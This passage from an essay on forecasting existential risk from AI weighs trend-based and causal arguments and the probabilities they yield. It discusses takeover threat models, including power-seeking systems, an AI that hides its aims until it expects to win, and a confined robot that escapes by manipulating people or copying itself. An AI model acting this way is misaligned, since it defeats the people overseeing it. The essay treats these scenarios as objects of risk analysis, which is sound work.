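Shapira called Hanson's list a known trick, because anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by splitting it into enough parts. He could make survival look unlikely in the same way, by listing requirements such as excellent security at AI companies and governments that are able to pause development at the dangerous moments.

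Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an absurdly extreme example of this trick. Suppose a forecaster splits the next century into years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each one, because 99% feels reasonable for a year like 2093 that the forecaster knows nothing about. These estimates imply a 63% chance that AI kills everyone over the century, although the forecaster has learned nothing about AI.

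A list of steps can be wrong about whether every step is necessary. Hanson's foom scenario needs all seven of its steps, so it fails if any one of them fails. Shapira's list for safety works the same way only if every safeguard on it is necessary. If good security at the companies would be enough even without competent regulators, the safeguards are backups for one another, and catastrophe requires all of them to fail.

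Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, treat safeguards as backups. They describe four ways humanity might survive:

- The science proves too hard, so AI never becomes extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that leave us alone.
- People reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems.

If each of the four ways of avoiding destruction has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. It rises to 66% if each has a 10% chance of working, and falls to 1 in 10,000 if each has a 90% chance. Cappelen and colleagues consider 90% far too confident, and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%".

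Their calculation has the same form as Hanson's, although they start from survival and he starts from disaster. A person who is unsure about every item and gives each one 50% gets 6.25% from their four items and 0.8% from his seven. Some difference is reasonable, since foom is only one route to destruction and their list is meant to cover all of them. They also look thousands of years ahead and count some outcomes short of extinction. But this person's two answers differ eightfold only because the lists differ in length.

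Eliezer Yudkowsky named this error the *multiple stage fallacy*. According to Harms, he breaks it into three mistakes: people don't update enough on the earlier stages having happened, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they give middling probabilities to everything. In August 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the fourth should have been well above 50%.

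Harms accuses the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog of the same fallacy. The blogger estimated a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe, a 70% chance that better methods work if it doesn't, a 60% chance that people shut the systems down after a near miss, and a 20% chance that the systems couldn't defeat humanity anyway. The chance that all five protections fail is

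0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%.

The blogger knew about the fallacy. He replied that he had assumed at each stage that the earlier protections had failed, and that people often make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Both replies are fair, but his two figures of 70% look suspicious together. If ordinary training had failed to make AI safe, that would be evidence that the problem is hard, which should lower confidence in better methods. Lowering the second 70% to 40% doubles his total to 5.2%.

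### A common cause

Shapira's more important objection is that the takeover steps share a cause. He argues that if a system has improved by many orders of magnitude and has goals that conflict with ours, monitoring has probably already failed. If so, a forecaster who gives failed monitoring a separate 50% probability counts much of the same uncertainty twice.

A common cause can make an enormous difference. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some underlying condition holds. If it does, each of the seven steps has a 95% chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 5% chance. Considered alone, every step still has a probability of 50%, just as in Hanson's example. But the chance of all seven is now

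0.5 × 0.95^7 + 0.5 × 0.05^7 = 35%,

which is about 45 times the figure for independent steps.

Hanson replied that Shapira would then have to say what the underlying event is and why choices that look independent would follow from it. This is reasonable, because otherwise anyone could defend a long story by claiming that its steps are connected. One step can also make another less likely. For example, a system that improves very quickly may need a lot of chips and electricity, which would make it easier to notice.

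Shapira's candidate is a general goal-optimiser, a machine that can accept any goal and work out which actions will achieve it. He thinks the human brain is a primitive version of this and that engineers will build a far better one, quite possibly within three to ten years of the debate. The better machine would have broad abilities, make plans, and could outwit its monitors and rivals, so several takeover steps would follow from a single invention.

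Shapira's main evidence is the evolution of the human brain, which grew quickly after our ancestors separated from those of other apes. It seems to have stopped growing mainly because babies' heads could barely fit through their mothers' pelvises. Shapira infers that more intelligence would still have been an advantage, and computers don't face this limit on size. He adds that when engineers set out to beat animals at something, such as moving quickly, they usually succeed by a wide margin.

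Hanson doubts that intelligence explains human power. He points out that people had large brains for about half a million years, and he credits our success to culture, meaning the ability to notice what others do, pick out what is worth copying and copy it. He suspects that a brain a quarter the size might have been enough if it had the right features for this. He agrees that our descendants will be vastly more capable than we are. But he thinks Shapira's "optimisation power" may be just another name for all the separate abilities a society has accumulated. If so, no machine could rapidly increase it alone.

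Shapira objects that copying can't be the whole explanation, because someone has to come up with the things worth copying. An ape that could imitate physicists perfectly still wouldn't discover relativity. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, worries about AI but partly sympathizes with Hanson's doubt. He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, and that a lone, uneducated human might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

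The growth of the brain doesn't settle the question, because bigger brains may have been useful partly for absorbing more culture. Shapira has a better argument that accepts much of Hanson's view. Hanson thinks economies have grown mainly because innovations spread, and that invention usually matters less. A discovery could spread through a large AI system in under a millisecond, so AI could progress extremely quickly even if Hanson is right about culture. But rival companies' systems could share discoveries with each other just as fast, so the argument supports a sudden boom more than it supports one system defeating all the others.

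Changed values and loss of subservience also need a cause other than the optimiser, because a machine that is very good at achieving goals might pursue its owners' goals. Suppose the common cause in the example above covers only the other five steps, and these two remain independent at 50% each. The probability then falls from 35% to about 10%. If a machine whose values have changed almost always stops serving its owners, the two steps are effectively one, and the probability is about 19%. Both figures are far above Hanson's 1%, but they depend on an argument about what training does to a machine's values, and the evolution of the brain can't provide that argument.

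Shapira also says his fear doesn't depend on foom. He thinks an AI that could outmanoeuvre humanity would be dangerous even if it took decades to develop, unless people had learned to control it by then. Hanson's low probability for foom therefore doesn't apply to every kind of AI catastrophe.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument in his report doesn't depend on foom or on a single dominant AI. He observes that chimpanzees have lost control of their future even though no one person or institution rules the world. Similarly, humans could lose control of theirs to many competing AI systems.

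His argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand fairly accurately what they could do by gaining power over people. He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
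|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
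| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons on both sides of the uncertain premises. On the third premise, he says that developers choose systems by their behavior on some measure, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives. But he adds that training hard against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it, and that a system would pretend to be safe only if it cared about being deployed. On the fifth premise, he notes that $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of losing the whole world, but that a society that had let AI cause that much damage would already be in serious trouble.

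In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Under his original figures, treating the first two premises as certain would alone raise the estimate to 9.9%, the product of the remaining four.

He acknowledges that the result is unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. To check whether the answer depended on the number of premises, he rewrote the argument with three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this was a weak test because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

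He also mentions reasons his estimate could be too low or too high. AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of his premises is false, so if his probabilities for the premises are right, their product is a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe. But the whole picture seems to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that visions of this type are usually wrong. Most of the people he discusses it with also worry about it.

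The breakdown is more useful than the total because it helps people find where they disagree. Someone who expects institutions and other AI systems to contain the damage could lower Carlsmith's fifth figure from 40% to 5%, keep the other five, and get a total of 0.6%. Hanson's reasons for optimism about competition between AIs mainly concern the fifth premise, so arguing over whether companies will want to build such systems would probably not change his mind.

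### How much detail an argument needs

At the end of the 2024 debate, Hanson said it would have helped if Shapira had written out the scenario that worried him most. Shapira's position, which he sees as the simple default, is that people are close to building superintelligent AI but not to understanding how to control it. He thinks the most anyone can add is answers to particular objections.

People who fear an AI catastrophe have a good reason to avoid detailed scenarios. "An AI takes over the world" is at least as probable as "an AI takes over the world by blackmailing a banker and paying a laboratory to make a virus", because every case of the second is also a case of the first. Yet the longer version may feel more convincing. A critic who shows that no laboratory would accept the order has refuted only one of many scenarios.

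Forecasters can also sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. A beginner playing a strong chess program can't foresee its moves, but she can be confident that she will lose. Yudkowsky defends his own forecast by saying that endpoints can be easier to predict than the events along the way.

We can predict that a beginner will lose to a strong chess program without predicting its moves, because strong programs have beaten weak players many times and the rules prevent her from unplugging the computer or asking a stronger program for help. People facing a dangerous AI might be able to do both. Someone who argues that the AI would win doesn't have to predict its moves either, but does have to explain why the available countermoves would fail.

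A causal argument has to explain more if its endpoint is extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in very different conditions all over the world, and that some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. An argument that AI would cause extinction has to show why nobody would survive. Carlsmith's endpoint is easier to reach, because people could permanently lose power without dying.

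### The charge that the argument is untestable

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that companies using anything like today's training methods will produce AI systems with strange preferences that nobody intended. They argue that once such systems are more powerful than humans, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that the book offers parables instead of the evidence it needs. They founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work, critics say, will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer.

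Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares ask them for a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, not for a demonstration of a hostile superintelligence. They consider a theory that is only about future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable". They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to predict today's language models, or how easily companies would get them to behave in a friendly way, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with all of this from the start.

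Barnett and colleagues compare the suspicion that friendly AI systems have hidden motives to the suspicion that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone. Nothing about the cookies rules this out, but the idea isn't plausible without specific evidence of a plot. They say the same of the "logically possible" hypothesis that AI systems are only pretending to be nice.

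However, we dismiss the possibility of poisoning partly because people have shared food countless times and we know a lot about what coworkers want. We have no comparable record for machines that could get away with taking over, and Yudkowsky's Ponzi parable showed why the good behaviour of weaker machines is poor evidence of how stronger ones would behave.

S.K.'s *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* answers the essay's complaint that the book has no clear premises by summarising the book's chapters as a series of claims. In his summary, intelligence is the source of human power, and researchers can't yet read an AI's mind well enough to know why it acts as it does. Training gives a system goals that match, at best, what was rewarded, and those goals are hard to predict and unlikely to be good for us. An AI that came into conflict with humanity would win. These claims form a causal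 argument whose steps people can dispute separately. But S.K. has no good answer to the complaint that the theory is fitted to events afterwards. He replies that nobody knows of a goal that would be safe to give a powerful AI, which is a different point.

Barnett and colleagues dispute the step about training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having children and produced creatures who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution could shape the brain only through genes, which contain none of what a person learns in life. *Gradient descent*, the usual method of training AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think gradient descent is more like human learning, and people raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest tend to condemn it as adults.

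A commenter on the essay's EA Forum post replied that adjusting every connection isn't the same as controlling the result. Developers choose a fairly simple measure of success and a rule for updating the network, and they don't know what most of the adjustments do. This seems right, but it only weakens the contrast with evolution and doesn't show that the resulting values will be dangerous.

Another disputed claim is that engineers will get only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people can test their methods only on AI systems too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do it. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between, when AI systems will be about as hard to control as Microsoft, which nobody can just switch off but which can't conquer the world. Developers could find and fix problems during that period, as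 they have with each new generation of chatbots. That would help with problems that appear early, but much less with a system that behaved well until it expected to win, and whether systems would do that is also disputed.

The charge that the argument is untestable is therefore only partly right. Researchers can already study whether training produces unintended goals and whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. They can't safely test whether a superintelligent system would defeat humanity. A claim that nobody can test may still be true, but the near-certainty expressed in the book's title is hard to justify. Near-certainty that such a system would be harmless is just as hard to justify.

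### Whether a model could settle it

If an experiment is too dangerous, a formal model might do instead. Kovarik and colleagues examine what such a model would have to include. They take no position on whether AI will cause extinction. They consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, if a machine pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, and they lay out an argument for it with a reason attached to each premise:

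- People can't specify their values perfectly, because ideas like "happiness" or "being alive" are very hard to define in physical terms.
- A machine with a slightly wrong goal has an incentive to disrupt its surroundings, because it can take apart almost anything for resources.
- Enough disruption would kill everyone, because humans depend on their bodies and their environment.
- Restrictions on a sufficiently powerful machine will fail, because the world offers many ways around them.

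They illustrate the last premise with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot might persuade a person to act for it, copy itself to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or do something its designers had never thought of.

Each premise restricts which models could be informative. A model in which the machine chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" can't test the first premise, because it leaves out the difficulty of defining harm. An informative model also has to let the machine take apart nearly anything and include an outcome that represents extinction. To test the last premise, it has to give the machine at least one way around restrictions, such as other agents it can manipulate or the ability to copy itself. The model's designers must also have tried to make the model reasonably accurate.

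For a rigorous answer, experts would also have to find a strategy for the machine in the model and prove that it is close to the best. They can do this for simple problems and some forms of poker, but those leave out nearly everything the argument is about. Nobody can do it for the real world, which includes all of it. Each requirement makes a model more complicated, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model meeting all of them would be too complex to analyse rigorously. They suggest that extinction from AI may be "invisible to current scientific methods", whether or not the danger is real.

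This conclusion may be too pessimistic. A rough model can refute a bad argument if it represents the right mechanism. Bob didn't need a perfect simulation of the solar system to show that Alice's rocket would miss. Kovarik and colleagues accept that a model too complex for proofs could still be useful for experiments. They also hope that researchers can divide the question into smaller ones and study those with simpler models. One group might study how harmful a slightly wrong goal becomes as a machine gets better at pursuing it, while another studies how long different restrictions on the machine keep working. Researchers would still have to work out how the answers fit together, because a restriction that works on a machine with harmless goals may fail on one that is trying to escape.

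## Combining a trend and a causal argument in one probability

Forecasters can combine the causal argument for AI catastrophe with the historical trend even though nobody has proved or refuted the argument. The more likely they think the argument is to be sound, the more weight they can give it relative to the trend.

### The mixture formula

Let C stand for the catastrophe and S for the argument being sound, which here means that its premises are true and that it gets the size of the risk about right. Then

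P(C) = P(S) × P(C | S) + P(not S) × P(C | not S).

The first term is the credence that the argument is sound times the risk if it is. The second term is the credence that the argument is unsound times the risk in that case. A forecaster can estimate the risk in the second term from the trend, since without the argument she has no special reason to think AI will differ from earlier technologies.

Suppose she thinks the argument has a 10% chance of being sound, that catastrophe has a 50% chance if it is, and that the trend suggests a risk of 0.1%. Her total is

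0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.001 = 5.1%.

If she gives the argument only a 1% chance of being sound, the total is

0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.6%.

In the 10% case, she is 90% sure that the trend is the right guide, but her estimate of 5.1% is about fifty times the trend's figure of 0.1%. Nearly all of her estimate comes from an argument she thinks is probably wrong. Doubling the trend's figure to 0.2% would raise her estimate only to 5.2%.

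Relying on the trend alone means setting P(S) to zero, and relying on the argument alone means setting it to one. Both violate Cromwell's rule, so Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira should each give some weight to the other's method. With the figures above, Hanson must think the argument has less than a 1.8% chance of being sound to reach his estimate of below 1%. To reach roughly 50%, Shapira must be almost certain that the argument is sound, or put the risk well above 50% if it is. They then disagree mostly about P(S).

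Checking the argument's steps and asking how often similar arguments have turned out to be right can help a forecaster choose that number, which the bare possibility of foom doesn't determine. The second check gives Hanson a reasonable objection to 10%. Suppose a forecaster considered twenty unrelated arguments that some new technology would cause a catastrophe, and gave each a 10% chance of being sound and a 50% risk of catastrophe if it was. She would have to accept a probability of about 64% that at least one of the twenty catastrophes would happen. If she finds that absurd, she should give most such arguments less than 10%, and should have a specific reason for making AI an exception.

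The trend's probability can also matter more than it does in this example. Zach Freitas-Groff's reference classes gave starting probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. If the causal argument has a 10% chance of being sound, the total is 5.0% with the lowest starting probability and 20% with the highest, and most of that 20% comes from the trend.

Even if the foom argument is wrong, people could still lose power gradually to many competing AI systems, as Joe Carlsmith fears. A forecaster who takes both accounts seriously can add a term for each, as long as the weights add up to one. For example, she might give foom a 5% chance of being the right account, with a 50% risk of catastrophe if it is, and gradual loss of power a 10% chance, with a 20% risk. If she leaves the other 85% to the trend, her total is 4.6%. She has to take the weight for any further account from the others, so she can't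 keep raising the total just by thinking of more accounts.

### The Large Hadron Collider

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same formula to scientific reports that find a risk to be tiny. Suppose a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. If the chance that the argument has a serious flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given such a flaw is also one in a thousand, the overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be that the report's argument was flawed.

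Experts may make mistakes more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers never get retracted. Hospital staff get the drug dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of the cases studied, even though lives depend on it.

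The flaw can lie in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. They made this mistake even though they understood the physics and knew lives were at stake. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without accounting for radioactive decay, which heats the planet from inside and was unknown in his day.

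Particle accelerators are the main test case. One analysis of an earlier American accelerator put the chance that it would create matter some people feared would swallow the Earth at below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the analysis calculated.

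Ord and colleagues apply this to the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva, which was about to start when they wrote. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, so if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster would have to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the Collider would be acceptable only if the chance of disaster, given a flaw, was below 0.15%. They point out that people have "very little idea" what that chance is, and they want a substantive argument before anyone assumes it is so low.

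"Probing the Improbable" doesn't conclude that the Collider was dangerous. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and most flawed arguments that a bridge will stand are probably about bridges that do stand. The formula needs a separate estimate of the risk if the argument fails, and finding the flaw doesn't supply one. In the AI dispute, refuting Hanson's reasons for expecting innovations to stay small doesn't show that foom is likely, and refuting Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show that AI is safe.

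Scientists can reduce the problem by offering several arguments for the same conclusion. A 2008 analysis gave three reasons not to fear that the Collider would destroy the Earth by creating a black hole. The first was that any black hole would evaporate almost immediately. If that was wrong, a stable black hole should at least be unable to shed its electric charge. Black holes created by particles from space would then get stuck in the Earth, and the Earth's survival would show that they are harmless. If that was wrong too, any black hole able to swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million.

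Hanson also has several arguments against foom, but Shapira argues that they could fail together if the takeover steps share a cause. A one-in-a-million estimate of AI doom is therefore unreliable if it comes from multiplying probabilities based on Hanson's reasons for doubt. If the reasoning behind that estimate has a 5% chance of being badly wrong, and the risk in that case is 10%, the total risk is about 0.5%.

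The same reasoning limits how confident anyone can be that AI will kill everyone. Suppose an argument implies a 99.9% chance of this, but has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 5% if it is flawed. The overall risk is then about 90%, and it drops to 62% if the chance of a flaw is 40%. Someone who wants to stay above 99% has to claim that an argument with many steps, about machines nobody has built, is more reliable than the published work of physicists and doctors. Moderate estimates change much less. If the argument implies a 50% risk, the same 10% chance of a flaw lowers the overall risk only to 45.5%.

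Ord and colleagues note that their own argument might also be flawed. Even if there were a 90% chance that people should simply believe the report's estimate of one in a billion, the remaining 10% would raise the combined probability to about one in ten million.

### When a quiet record is evidence of safety

In the examples above, the trend only supplied the risk to use if the causal argument fails. The historical record can also change the credence that the argument is sound. How much it should do so depends on the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. For a hypothesis of danger and a hypothesis of safety,

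new odds of danger = old odds × P(evidence | danger) / P(evidence | safety).

If the evidence is equally likely under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A record with few incidents is therefore evidence of safety only if we would expect more incidents from dangerous AI.

The fraud in Yudkowsky's Ponzi parable pays its investors until it collapses. In a similar case, an investor sees a fund's suspiciously steady returns and is 90% sure that it is a fraud, so her odds are 9 to 1. She then sees 24 monthly payments arrive on time. An honest fund would certainly have made them all. If the only fraud she suspects is one whose founder pays everyone for three years and then disappears, that fraud would have made them all too. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and she should still be 90% sure.

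If she instead suspects a fraud with a 5% chance of collapsing each month, the payments are some evidence against it, because such a fraud would last 24 months only 29% of the time. Her odds of fraud fall from 9:1 to about 2.6:1, or a 72% probability, so she should still keep her money.

Shapira's hypothesis that AI is harmless until it reaches some threshold of capability resembles the case of the founder who pays everyone for three years. If the threshold is well above today's systems, years of harmless chatbots have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they don't change the probability of the hypothesis.

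But few people know where the threshold would be, and uncertainty about its position makes the record informative. Suppose a forecaster divides future progress into ten levels. She gives a 50% chance that there is no deadly threshold among them, and a 5% chance to each level of being the threshold. AI then passes four levels without harm. Those four possibilities are gone, and the remaining probabilities have to add up to one again:

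| | Before | After four harmless levels |
|---|---|---|
| No deadly threshold in the ten levels | 50% | 62.5% |
| A deadly threshold at some level still to come | 30% | 37.5% |
| The next level is the threshold | 5% | 6.25% |

Her credence that there is any deadly threshold has fallen from 50% to 37.5%, so sceptics are right that the harmless record is some evidence against one. Yet the next level now looks slightly more dangerous than it did at the start. Both changes follow from the same evidence, and reporting only one of them is misleading.

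Other versions of the danger hypothesis predict accidents before the catastrophe. A system that is bad at hiding its aims might try to seize money or computers and get caught, or an AI might do a great deal of damage without ending civilisation. The $1 trillion of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise would be a warning of this kind. If a theory of risk also implies how often smaller disasters should happen, Ord and colleagues recommend testing it by comparing that rate with how often they do happen.

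Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to the hypothesis that AI is dangerous, and thinks that if it is, a serious AI accident has an 80% chance of happening in the next few years. If AI is safe, she puts the chance of such an accident at only 10%, from ordinary carelessness. If no accident happens, her credence in the danger hypothesis falls from 10% to 2.4%. If one does, it rises to 47%. If she uses this hypothesis as the causal argument in the mixture formula, with the same 50% and 0.1% risks as before, the total risk is 1.3% after a period with no accident and about 24% after an accident.

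People who worry about AI often believe in a mixture of these hypotheses. Suppose the forecaster had divided her 10% equally between the version with warning accidents and a version with no warning. After the same quiet period, her total credence in danger falls to 6.4%, and more than four fifths of that is now in the version without warning. She can legitimately shift her emphasis in this way, but she can't keep her total at 10% by moving all her credence to the version without warning, because the quiet period was evidence against the version with warning accidents.

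The calculation gives some support to Matthew Barnett and colleagues' complaint that doomsayers fit their theory to events afterwards. Someone who expected warning accidents, and now says their absence is what a cunning AI would arrange, should lower their estimate, but someone who gave no weight to warnings from the start doesn't have to. Few people wrote down in advance how they divided their credence, so critics often can't tell which case applies.

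### Whether survivors can learn from their survival

Some researchers conclude that humanity's survival is poor evidence of safety, even if a dangerous world would very probably have killed everyone, because only survivors can review the record. Their argument appeals to an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) raised this problem for accelerators in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* They answered the physicists' reassurance about particles from space by arguing that observers always find themselves on a planet that has survived. In their view, Earth's survival doesn't even rule out that a typical region of space is wiped clean of life every 10,000 years and that ours has been extremely lucky.

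They found evidence without this bias in the age of the Earth. If cosmic catastrophes were frequent, nearly all civilisations would arise on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe reached them. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They calculated from this, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. Nature produces dangerous collisions at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do, so the risk from accelerators should be below one in a trillion per year.

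Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom gave the most influential general version of the argument in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). If 200 planets like ours each have a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption in some period, about 100 will have one. If humans survive an eruption only 10% of the time, people will remain on about 10 of those planets, and on the 100 or so that had no eruption. The survivors would find a past eruption on only 10 of their 110 planets, or 1 in 11, when the true rate was 1 in 2, so the geological record would understate the danger by a factor of 5.5.

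The factor grows as the event becomes deadlier. Ćirković and colleagues write that, for events that would certainly kill everyone, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". On that view, a run of 81 inventions that didn't cause extinction would be no evidence of how likely an invention is to cause it.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic about survivors but argues that it leaves out relevant evidence. The arithmetic assumes a known rate of eruptions and calculates what survivors will see. Investigators don't know the rate, and life's long survival is itself evidence that the rate is low. In a long record, this evidence lowers the estimate by as much as the selection effect raises it, so the best estimate is close to the observed rate.

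If each invention has a 5% chance of causing extinction, people survive 81 inventions in about 16 of 1,000 worlds, compared with about 922 of 1,000 if the chance is 0.1%. With 1,000 worlds of each kind at the start, about 98% of the surviving worlds are therefore the safer ones. Surviving all 81 inventions is evidence for the lower risk, with a likelihood ratio of about 59 to 1, even though no survivor could have seen any other record.

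Thomas also considers the worry that survivors differ from ordinary investigators because they couldn't have collected any other evidence. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who watches it from Mars and would have lived whatever happened here. Jill can treat the Earth's long survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything she does about the eruptions. The only important difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which has no bearing on how common deadly eruptions are.

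Defenders of the selection effect often compare survivors to people in a badly designed study. If a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet, he learns nothing about the diet from the fact that none of them died of a heart attack at 60. Thomas replies that if the researcher had instead picked ten young people at random and all ten had reached 100, that would be impressive evidence for the diet. A clean record among survivors can therefore be worthless or very informative, depending on how they came to be in the sample.

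Some survivors will still be badly misled. In the inventions example, people in 16 dangerous worlds would conclude that they were probably safe. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) points out that ordinary Bayesian inference has never guaranteed a good answer for every possible set of data. Someone who tosses a fair coin ten times and gets ten heads will also be misled, but nobody thinks this makes coin tosses useless as evidence. The paper notes one difference between the cases. In problems about observers, other people may really have the alternative data, whereas the other results of a coin toss are only hypothetical.

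Thomas's case seems stronger, but it assumes that people in ordinary situations should match their credences to known chances, without first working out what they would believe if they had no idea who they were. He acknowledges that philosophers disagree about this. If he is right, Tegmark and Bostrom didn't need the age of the Earth. Survival alone would give a stricter limit than their method does at 95% confidence, with catastrophes at least 4.5 billion years apart on average instead of 2.5 billion. Ord and colleagues had cited the neglect of selection effects as a proven flaw in an accelerator safety argument, and that example would fail. The published correction would then be the mistake, which would still show how easily experts get such arguments wrong.

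Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, found that the selection effect probably makes little difference. Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, we would have had only about one chance in a million of lasting that long. They then allowed for the time humans needed to become able to study their own past. In their simplest model, this changed the upper limits on the yearly risk by less than a factor of two, however slow that development usually is. This is because the few species that managed it in a very dangerous world would have done so quickly, and so would look back on a short history. The exception is a model in which the development always takes nearly 200,000 years, which they consider implausible.

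Survival is therefore good evidence that natural extinction risks are low, but very weak evidence about AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude dangers our ancestors never faced, and Tegmark and Bostrom say their limit doesn't generally cover disasters that new technology makes possible. Humans were equally likely to survive those 200,000 years whether or not advanced AI is deadly, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Humanity's survival of 81 inventions is more relevant, but only to the extent that AI resembles them.

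The selection effect doesn't apply to AI accidents that leave most people alive. If an AI system shut down a country's power grid and killed thousands of people, the survivors would notice. A forecaster who rejects Thomas's argument can therefore still use a lack of such accidents as evidence against any theory that predicted them.

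## The burden of proof, and acting under uncertainty

A forecaster who combines a trend with a causal argument has to estimate how likely the argument is to be sound. Some people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe decline to give an estimate, because they think nobody knows enough about AI's future to make one. Their critics reply that ignorance is no reason to feel safe. The two sides therefore disagree about who has to make a case first and what to do in the meantime.

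### Whether uncertainty favours safety

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues against trying to predict what AI will bring. He points out that nobody at the start of printing, or of the fossil fuel era, had much idea of what would follow. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which means treating every specific scenario, including extinction, as pretty unlikely. He thinks worriers go wrong because destroying things is easier than creating them, so a person who imagines the future from scratch can easily describe how it might all end but struggles to describe how everything might hold together. She becomes more pessimistic the longer she thinks about it.

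Such a bias is plausible, and it gives people some reason to discount their own fears, though not by any particular amount. But Cowen doesn't apply his agnosticism evenly, since he expects AI to do considerably more good than harm. If nobody can foresee the effects of a radical new technology, he can't foresee that either. He could answer that fire and printing turned out well on balance, but then he is extending a trend and has to show that AI belongs in the same class.

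The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) that it is a fallacy to reason that a situation will be fine because nobody can predict anything about it. He imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. People would have no idea what was going to happen, but they wouldn't conclude that the ship was harmless.

Alexander then looks for a better argument that Cowen might have had in mind. Perhaps Cowen means that hardly anything ever threatens to kill all of humanity, so a prediction of extinction needs strong evidence. Alexander replies that humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, but that on about a dozen occasions one of our ancestors gave rise to a more intelligent species, and each time the new species wiped out the old one. Or perhaps Cowen means that extinction is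 only one of a great many possible futures. Alexander replies that, by this reasoning, people could make the starship safer just by thinking of more harmless things that aliens might want, such as buying uranium or converting us to their religion. Or Cowen may mean that a claim nobody has proved has a probability of zero. Alexander recalls that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors reassured people that there was no evidence the virus could spread between humans, when nobody had studied the question.

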